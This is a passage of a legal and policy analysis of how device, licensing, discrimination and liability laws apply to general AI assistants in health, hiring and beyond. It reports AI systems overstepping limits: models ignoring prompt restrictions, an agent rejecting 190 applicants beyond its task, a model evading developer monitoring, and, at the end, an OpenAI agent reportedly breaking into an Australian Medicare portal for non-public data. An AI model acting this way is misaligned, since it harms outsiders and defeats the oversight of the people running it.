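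Breaking the rules was not necessarily bad for the patient. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for clinicians, but first-aid courses teach some of it, such as CPR or naloxone for an overdose. An assistant that strictly obeyed the prompt might have withheld that first-aid advice. Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because their table shows Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

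Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, and OpenAI did not offer GPT-4 for the use studied, so the study does not show that GPT-4 was a device. Such models would likely count as devices if their makers marketed them for clinical decisions, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a summary from the research institute where Weissman is a fellow. The result matters more for a company that wants to sell a general model to clinicians as exempt software, because a prompt alone would not have kept the two models studied within the exemption. The 2026 guidance would not change that for the emergencies, because it is lenient towards single recommendations only when the decision is not urgent.

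Both models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions better. According to TechTarget, a later study compared how well 21 chatbots, including GPT-5, reasoned about diagnosis, tests and treatment. That doesn't show whether a model can withhold advice it is able to give.

### Health assistants for the public

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the product helps them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore ways to stay healthy. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

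In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's chatbot is a medical device. They say people will predictably use it to avoid paying to see a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI has not built in restrictions to prevent this, they consider the omission a deliberate design choice, which the FDA can treat as evidence of intent. They add that poorer users have the strongest financial reason to believe a false all-clear.

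The argument about missing restrictions is too broad on its own. It would make every general assistant that answers health questions a medical device, including ordinary ChatGPT, and the FDA would have to review products with no fixed list of conditions or users. The case for treating ChatGPT Health as a device is stronger because OpenAI built it to work with medical records and advertises help with test results. Explaining what an abnormal result could mean for a particular patient is close to diagnosis, even with a disclaimer, unlike explaining a medical term or drafting questions for an appointment. The FDA can treat a product as a device because of one function, even if its other functions are harmless.

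OpenAI could not use the exemption for clinicians' software because its product advises patients. The FDA says that software giving patients medical recommendations meets the definition of a medical device, though the agency may choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that another exclusion covers software for a healthy lifestyle, provided it is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists some claims the agency accepts, such as helping people manage stress or keep a healthy weight. The January revision mainly helped makers of wearables, who can now offer estimates of measures such as blood pressure as wellness features, subject to conditions. For example, the estimates may not guide clinical action or substitute for an authorised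 device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). The exclusion easily covers an assistant that suggests a walking routine, but not one that interprets a user's liver tests.

As of May, the FDA was leaving ChatGPT Health unregulated, according to Martin and Peile. That gives people free and immediate help, including people who can't easily see a doctor, but good answers in a laboratory test do not prove that the help improves their choices. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the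 comparison group. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to test health assistants with the people who will use them.

FDA review would not guarantee that a general assistant had been tested on whether it improves patients' health. Researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI-based devices on the agency's list had been tested this way, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. Many makers only had to show that a new device was substantially equivalent to an existing one.

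### The FDA's advisers on AI therapy

Mental health tools also divide into products with a medical purpose and general assistants that people use for medical purposes. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none was a generative AI product for mental health.

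The FDA asked the committee about an imaginary therapy product built on a language model, in several versions:

- **Prescribed to adults with major depression.** Members thought it could shorten waits and reach more people, but might miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice. They wanted trials that compared it with more than a waiting list and counted the safety events it missed.
- **Sold without a prescription.** They considered this much riskier, especially if the product also made the diagnosis. In their view, current AI could not reliably detect suicidal thoughts or rule out other illnesses.
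- **Used by people aged 21 or under.** They wanted large trials and continuous oversight by clinicians, and were very uncomfortable with any use without a prescription.

Speakers disagreed about the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth said that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly in a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot his team trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. Brooke Trainum, of the professional association APA, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Even if Jacobson's trial is good evidence for Therabot, it shows little about a general assistant, because his team wrote the training material specifically for therapy, monitored every message during the trial and stepped in when necessary.

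The disagreement about wellness products is more important for general assistants. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash helps people with stress and relationships, argued that well-designed wellness products are low-risk and that the existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The wellness guidance that followed in January allows claims about managing stress, which leaves room for products like Ash. It doesn't resolve Zuckerman's objection, because people using a product marketed for stress can still bring up other problems.

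### The European route from device to high-risk system

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is likewise a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Evidence of this intention includes the label, the instructions and the promotional materials.

The EU has no general exemption for software that supports clinicians. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. Under the FDA's guidance, drug interaction warnings can be exempt. The same program could therefore need a conformity assessment in France but no FDA review in the US.

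Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. The device regulation sorts products into classes by risk and requires this assessment for class IIa and above, which normally includes software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions. The AI Act's duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028, but the device rules already apply.

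A general assistant with no stated medical purpose is outside both, even if it often answers medical questions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers tell people not to use these models for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly does. It adds that existing models would probably not meet the device rules. The European Commission has proposed treating high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's purpose, but that proposal interprets the AI Act. It would not by itself make the assistant a medical device, because the device regulation has its own definition.

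An integrator that builds a medical product on a general model does have a medical purpose, but it may struggle to prove that the product is safe. A manufacturer must identify, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of its device. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities of these models conflict with that process, even after fine-tuning for a medical task. A product for summarising referrals may also be able to suggest a drug dose, and the manufacturer can't easily list everything else it might do. Updates are also a problem, because EU rules require the manufacturer to assess and validate changes in a controlled way. The FDA lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for a defined range of updates. This may suit a product whose underlying model changes often, but it would not help much if nobody can predict how a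 new model will behave.

### Colorado's exemptions for health care

Colorado's 2026 act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 with enforcement paused, covers decisions about access to health care. But it exempts bodies covered by the health privacy law HIPAA, which include most of the organisations that make those decisions. The exemption also covers contractors when they provide services to those bodies. A health care provider qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado.

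The Colorado General Assembly still requires these organisations to tell patients, in a general notice they can combine with others, that they use advanced technologies. A hospital that uses automated decision-making technology to decide whether a patient gets financial help or discounted care must also describe the tool's role, the types of information it relied on, and how to ask for corrections and human review. The hospital does not have to give this explanation when a tool influences which treatment the patient gets. The exemption does not cover the act's section on liability for discrimination.

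The act exempts medical devices subject to FDA oversight, but the developer of a health assistant can't easily claim the exemption while maintaining that its product is not a device. It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers software that the FDA considers a device but has chosen not to take action against, because "subject to oversight" could mean either that the FDA has legal authority over the software or that it actually supervises it.

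The act would rarely apply to ordinary health advice, because it covers decisions made about consumers, and a user who asks an assistant whether to see a doctor still makes their own decision. If a company not covered by HIPAA used the same assistant to choose which of its members get an appointment, the act could apply.

### Laws on who may practise a profession

Device law regulates a product before it goes on sale, while licensing laws regulate an activity, so a company's marketing matters less under some of them. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) noted that several states, including Illinois, had acted on AI and mental health before the FDA's advisers met. Some of the recent state laws prohibit the advice itself, while others prohibit only claims about who is giving it.

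| Law | What it prohibits | Unmarketed advice from a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's 2025 therapy law | Providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Possibly covered |
| Nevada's AB 406 (2025) | Claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care, or supplying AI specifically programmed to do so | Probably not covered |
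| California's AB 489 (2025) | Terms in an AI product's advertising or functions that imply a health care licence | Covered only if the reply implies a licence |
| Illinois's rules on legal practice | Practising law without a licence | Disputed |

Illinois's law, enacted in August 2025, goes furthest of the three AI laws. It prohibits providing therapy as well as advertising it, so the state could argue that an assistant breaks the law by guiding a user through treatment for panic attacks, even if the developer never mentioned mental health. The developer would reply that the act defines therapy as a service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and that a general assistant isn't provided for that purpose. The act also exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. The developer's reading seems better when the assistant gives a single supportive answer,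 and weaker when it remembers a user's symptoms and guides them through a course of exercises over several weeks.

The words "specifically programmed" in Nevada's law probably protect a general assistant, since its developer did not program it specifically for therapy. This reasoning does not cover a character within the assistant that calls itself a therapist, because the law also prohibits claims that the AI is one.

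California's AB 489, which has applied since 1 January 2026, extends existing bans on posing as a licensed health professional to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers how a product functions as well as its advertising, so a reply that begins "as your doctor" could violate it even without any marketing. The law protects people from being misled about who is advising them but leaves the quality of the advice to other rules, so the same advice without those words would be lawful under AB 489 even if it were bad.

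Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman who tried to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The case is the most direct test of how licensing law applies to legal advice from a product not marketed for that purpose. The insurer objects to the cost of answering her court filings. Suits by users who say a chatbot injured them depend on different rules of liability.

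Publishing general information about the law is not legal practice, but applying the law to a particular person's situation can be. An assistant does this whenever a user describes a dispute and asks what to file, so the insurer does not need to show that OpenAI advertised legal services. The counterargument is that people may represent themselves with the help of any books, forms or software they like. Licensing rules also developed to govern people, who can take an exam and lose their licence, so a court might doubt that software "practises" anything. OpenAI could also raise a free speech defence like the one xAI used against Colorado's old act.

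The practical stakes are similar in law and medicine. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no source of advice about their case except ChatGPT, and a broad ruling would take that advice away from the people it helps as well as those it misleads. Under a narrow ruling, the other side in a lawsuit would still have to pay to answer bad filings, and the user would still bear the consequences of losing. If the insurer won on a broad theory, developers would have to train their assistants to recognise when a user asking about the law is asking about their own case, and most people who ask about the law probably have their own case in mind.

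## Who is liable when a decision causes harm

Most AI laws don't provide compensation for people harmed by an AI assistant, such as an applicant it wrongly screened out or a patient who followed its bad advice. A regulator can penalise the company, but the injured person must claim damages under laws on discrimination, credit reports or defective products. Those laws apply to employers, reporting agencies and manufacturers, and it is often unclear whether the developer of a general-purpose model is any of these.

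### Penalties and damages

Under Colorado's 2026 act, only the attorney general can enforce the duties to give notices, explanations and human review. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company first gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. A rejected applicant who never received a notice can complain but can't sue over the missing notice, because the act creates no new private right of action. Under the EU AI Act, people can similarly complain to an authority, which can fine the company, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The GDPR does, so someone harmed by an unlawful automated decision may be able to claim compensation under it.

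To win damages, a person needs a law that lets them sue, a defendant whom that law covers, and proof that the defendant caused a loss. The employer is the obvious defendant for the 190 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. US discrimination law covers employers however they choose their staff, and under Colorado's act, using an automated tool is no excuse. The applicants could allege intentional discrimination or disparate impact, which is the employment version of the effects test in lending law.

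Private suits have become more important since April 2025, when an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *Algorithm as Agent*, a September 2026 law review essay by Chang, points out that the order did not change the text of the employment statutes. But an applicant usually knows only about their own rejections, and one employer's choices rarely reveal a pattern. A company that supplies screening software to thousands of employers may have better evidence, which is one reason to sue it.

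### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that it was only a software vendor. She held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting or advancing applicants. The statutes do not distinguish between delegating that function to a person and to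 software.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor were not an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. Under the ruling, the maker of an ordinary tool does not become an employer's agent when the employer misuses the tool. For example, a spreadsheet company is not liable if an employer uses its software to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. Seyfarth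 takes the contrast between Workday and the spreadsheet company to suggest that the degree of automation and decision-making authority mattered to the result.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that participating in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, so the claim could continue even if no applicant was rejected until an employer acted on the rating. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations in practice, but not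 if they treat them as one input among several.

In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the same. The age claim remains in the case, but a higher court could still agree with Workday. In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters in the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a disability claim alleging that the software marks people down for indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment.

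More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In the two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

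That criticism of the applicants' statements is reasonable, since most people who apply for a job don't get it, but it doesn't show that the features treat older applicants fairly. To find out, someone would have to compare the ratings of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and Workday says the data exchanged in the case contain no ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

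### Whether a model's developer can be an agent

An integrator that sells a hiring product built on another company's language model is in much the same position as Workday. The model's developer is further removed, because the employer delegated screening to the integrator and may never have dealt with the developer. An applicant would therefore have to show that the integrator delegated part of the screening to the developer. Agency law allows an agent to appoint a subagent, but the developer must have agreed to act on the employer's behalf, and selling metered access to a model to anyone who pays does not look much like such an agreement.

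Lin emphasizes the function that was delegated, which gives the applicant a better argument. If the integrator's product uses the model to identify the best candidates and displays the result, the model does the evaluating. If the product uses the model only to extract years of experience, then ranks people with its own formula, the developer is more like the maker of a spreadsheet.

When a recruiter uses a public assistant, there is no integrator between the recruiter and the developer. Chang compares hiring software with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. In Chang's analysis, the journalist remained the decision-maker because the journalist chose the prompt and judged the output. The recruiter also chose the prompt, but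 judged only ten applications and let the assistant eliminate 190 people, so in that respect the recruiter's case is closer to *Mobley*.

Applicants still have difficulty showing that the developer consented to act for the employer. A developer that advertises its assistant for shortlisting has arguably agreed to do that work for employers, but one whose terms forbid this use has a strong defense. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has an even stronger one. Chang argues that such a developer has no agency relationship with an employer who runs the model, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

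California's employment regulations of October 2025 adopt a similar theory. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises, including through an automated decision system. The word "indirectly" might help an applicant bring a claim against the model's developer as well as the integrator.

### The suit against Eightfold

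Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring platform Eightfold in January 2026, mainly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. They did not allege discrimination. The FCRA regulates companies that compile reports about people for others to use in credit, employment and similar decisions. An employer must give an applicant a disclosure and get their permission before obtaining such a report. Applicants also have the right to dispute mistakes.

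Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Eightfold gathered information from social media and other online sources and sold candidate-ranking tools to large employers. The platform allegedly scored each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that it labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. The applicants say these were consumer reports that they never had a chance to see or correct.

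This approach avoids the hardest parts of *Mobley* because the applicants don't have to prove that the scores were biased or that Eightfold made hiring decisions for anyone. They do have to prove that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, meaning a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems and use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

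A 2019 ruling supports that kind of defence. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency when lenders used its software to assess borrowers. The court reasoned that a tool's user does the assessing, not its maker. Eightfold's position is weaker than Fannie Mae's if, as the complaint alleges, Eightfold collected some of the information itself.

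If a recruiter uploads applications to a general assistant and asks for a ranking, the assistant's developer would have a better defence than Eightfold, because the employer supplied the information and the developer did not set out to produce reports on job applicants. The defence weakens if the assistant searches the web for each applicant and writes a profile, because the employer then receives information that the developer's system collected. The developer could still argue that it never intended to supply employment reports, and terms forbidding that use would support the argument. If an integrator designed the profile and sold it to employers, the integrator would usually be the easier target for a claim.

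### How Colorado divides the fault

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's act addresses suppliers more directly. A developer or a deployer may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws for a consequential decision that a covered tool materially influenced, and the court decides each one's share of the fault. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the 2024 act had no such framework.

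A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The section also voids some indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Neither a developer nor an employer can use such a clause to shift damages for its own part in the discrimination to the other, but both can still buy insurance.

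Suppose an integrator, which counts as a developer under the act, sells an employer a product for shortlisting job applicants. The product consistently marks down applicants who attended women's colleges. The employer notices that few women reach the interview stage but keeps using it. A rejected applicant sues both companies and proves a loss of $100,000. The court attributes 70% of the fault to the employer, which ignored the warning sign, and 30% to the integrator, which never tested the product.

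In a variation of this case, the employer sets up a general-purpose assistant to make the shortlist, and the result is the same. The assistant's developer never promoted it for hiring decisions and forbade that use in all its materials.

| | Product sold for shortlisting | General assistant, hiring forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $30,000 | Nothing under this section |
| Employer pays | $70,000 | Probably $100,000 |
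| Contract clause making the employer cover the developer's liability | Void | Not void under this section, if the developer met its documentation duties |

The employer's payment in the right-hand column is uncertain because the section does not specify what happens to a share of fault that a court cannot charge to the developer. An employer might argue that the model was still 30% responsible, so the employer should pay only $70,000. If that argument succeeded, the applicant could lose $30,000, because the section creates no new joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one defendant. The better answer is that the employer was at fault for the entire loss because it chose a model that the developer had told it not to use this way. The section supports this reading because it preserves a deployer's liability for its own acts, expressly including unintended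 uses, if the developer met its documentation duties.

The exception for indemnity clauses can matter even when a developer is not liable. The developer then has no damages to pass on, but it could still face legal costs and claims under other laws. A term requiring the customer to cover those costs is enforceable if the rest of contract law allows it. A developer that never marketed its assistant for consequential decisions owed no documents for them, so it would normally meet the documentation condition without doing anything.

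Many policies fall between the two columns. For example, a developer's policy might permit résumé screening with human review. An employer whose recruiters review every result can then say that it used the tool as documented. If the employer lets an agent reject people without review, it has gone outside the documented use, and the developer can argue that it is not liable for those rejections.

The section takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. The court order in xAI's case prohibits enforcement by the attorney general. Discrimination claims by individuals are separate, so the order does not appear to delay these rules. The rules cannot limit a federal claim like Mobley's. An applicant could sue a vendor under both the act and federal law, and the vendor might be liable as an agent under one and not liable under the other.

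### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover older products. Under both, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

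The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Under the recitals, the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable if the component makes the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. If an integrator builds a model into a medical product, a defect in the model could therefore lead to a claim against its developer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

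A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product is presented, its reasonably foreseeable use, and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer that forbids medical questions but knows that people ask them has a weaker defence under this test than under Colorado's section on discrimination. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

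But the directive compensates only certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

The list does not include a lost job or a refused loan. Under the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. The 190 applicants would therefore have no claim under the directive, however defective the assistant was, and would have to rely on national discrimination law or the GDPR.

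For someone with a physical injury, the most useful changes concern evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, a claimant can also benefit from a presumption by showing that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

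Suppose a health assistant tells a patient to take ten times the normal dose of a medicine, and the patient is injured. The patient has a record of the conversation but no access to the developer's test results, the model version or earlier complaints. The court could order the developer to produce them, and if the developer refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective.

The developer might reply that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI assistant differs because its software produces the advice for a particular person. A wrong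 dose can therefore be evidence that the software works badly. Courts have not yet had to choose between these views under the new directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim that would become easier. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. The product rules went ahead without the directive, which would have been more useful to rejected applicants.

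### Suits over self-harm

American families have sued chatbot companies under general product liability law, without needing a law on AI. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

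The claim against Google is especially relevant to companies that supply an underlying model. Conway let it continue partly on the theory that Google had made a component of the app, since Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models. That reasoning would not necessarily cover a developer that only sold access to its model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling.

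*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general assistant, ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged emotional dependence and that its safeguards failed. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the service for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

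A developer's terms of use protect it less here than they would under Colorado's section 6-1-1707. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and developers know that some users are teenagers in distress. Causation is harder to prove for the families than for an applicant whom a shortlist directly excludes, because a jury would have to separate the effect of the conversations from everything else in a young person's life.

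Evidence can also be scarce. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint in a lawsuit over Google's Gemini and a 13-year-old girl relies on her school's logs of what she typed, so Gemini's replies appear only where she pasted or repeated them.

Product liability law fits these cases because the loss is a death or injury and the user deals with the developer's product directly, without an employer or bank in between. It would be much harder to apply to a rejected job applicant, who never used the product and whose loss is financial.

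### Who should pay

Employers and other deployers are most closely connected to a particular decision. They choose to use the tool, write the prompt, set the criteria and decide how many files a human reads. They also benefit from the time the tool saves recruiters. A developer may not know that the vacancy exists. Holding the developer liable for every decision could lead it to block lawful uses or monitor its customers' work, and both would disadvantage people who use the tool responsibly.

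An employer can't inspect the model and may have no practical way to test it. If employers bore the whole loss, the developer would have little reason to fix a fault that reappears in thousands of companies. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another employer, but if both employers use the same model, the second application may fail for the same reason. One repair by the developer could help more people than thousands of separate reviews, and the developer has most of the technical evidence.

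Developers and vendors answer that such liability would make their products too expensive or too risky to sell. Chang is unconvinced in the case of vendors that take part in decisions, because staffing agencies have faced liability as agents for decades and still do business. Chang also expects vendors and employers to divide the cost by contract. Colorado prevents much of that by making indemnities void. Without this rule, a developer found partly at fault could use its contracts to make customers pay its share. The rule takes some useful flexibility away from large companies with good lawyers, but a small employer that accepts standard terms online would not have negotiated them anyway.

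Dividing liability according to each party's control over the decision seems fairer than choosing one defendant for every case. An employer that asks for "recent graduates" should pay for the age discrimination that follows. A developer that promoted its model for hiring should pay a share if the model marks down the same group under many reasonable prompts. An integrator that set the prompt and sold the resulting product should rarely escape liability.

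Colorado's rule protects a developer that forbids customers from using its model for hiring, even if it knows they ignore the ban. That is reasonable if the developer enforces its terms, but hard to defend if it earns money from the forbidden use and does nothing to stop it. Legislators could protect only developers that take reasonable steps to prevent the use, such as having the model refuse obvious requests to rank job applicants. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent already works in a similar way.

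## Which frontier-model risks sector laws reach, and what else could be regulated

Legislators wrote sector laws for products with a stated use and for decisions about people, so those laws reach a new risk only if it involves such a product or decision. A job applicant whom an AI assistant wrongly screens out has a decision to challenge and an employer to hold responsible. Some of the gravest risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, involve neither, such as an agent breaking into a computer it was not instructed to enter or a model helping someone design a pathogen.

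### Four questions about each risk

The working parts of a sector law can serve as a test:

1. Is there a covered use, such as hiring or diagnosis, in which the tool has enough influence to trigger duties?
2. Is there an affected person whom the law protects?
3. Does the law make some company responsible?
4. Does that company have a duty that would reveal the problem, such as an audit, a notice or an incident report?

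A law can forbid something without giving anyone a way to discover it, so whether the law reveals the problem is a separate question. For example, an employer isn't allowed to reject a woman because she is a woman, but she can't tell from a standard rejection email whether that happened to her.

| Risk | Covered use | Affected person | Responsible party | Duty that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
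| Biased selection | Hiring, credit, housing and similar decisions | The rejected applicant | The employer or lender, and sometimes the integrator or developer | Bias audits in New York City, reasons for refused credit, notices in Colorado from 2027 |
| Wrong medical advice | Only if the maker intends a medical use or a licensing law applies | The patient | The maker of a medical device, but disputed for a general assistant | Review before sale and incident reports, for devices only |
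| Covert persuasion | In the EU, influencing votes and some harmful manipulation | Users who mostly don't know | Whoever built or instructed the system | None for ordinary conversations |
| An agent exceeding its task | Usually none | An outsider, such as the owner of a computer | The company running the agent, if someone can prove fault | Usually none |
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | None | The public | The attacker | None |
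| Dangerous behaviour inside the developer's company | None | Perhaps nobody yet | The developer | None |

Sector laws cover only biased selection reasonably fully, and even there an audit may cover just one prompt and one version of the model. Whether they cover medical advice depends on the maker's intention. A patient who sues under product liability law can sometimes obtain the developer's test results, but only after being injured.

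Covert persuasion is harder for sector laws to reach because the harm is spread across many people. If ten million people use an assistant that slants its answers about a tax proposal, and one in a hundred changes their mind as a result, that is 100,000 people. None of them can show it, because each saw only their own conversation and might have changed their mind anyway. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Its list of high-risk systems, Annex III, also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. But a slant the developer never intended would not bring an assistant under Annex III, and someone would have to notice the slant before either rule could help.

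A sector law can still cover an agent that exceeds its task if the task was hiring. If a recruiter asks for a shortlist and the agent also rejects 190 applicants, the employer has made 190 hiring decisions, whether or not it meant to. Sector laws leave a gap when the agent affects someone who has no dealings with the company.

People who plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon don't buy a product sold for that purpose, so a regulator has no intended purpose to examine. Governments regulate some related steps. For example, laboratories need permission to hold dangerous pathogens. Some companies that make DNA to order also check what their customers want to make. These controls may stop an attack, but they would not show that a model had helped to plan it.

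Sector law applies as usual when a developer uses its own model to choose staff. If the model instead evades the company's monitoring during research, no one has made a decision about a person. The first outsider with a complaint may be someone whose computer the model enters, as happened to an Australian government agency in June 2026.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages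 that a minister tabled in parliament.

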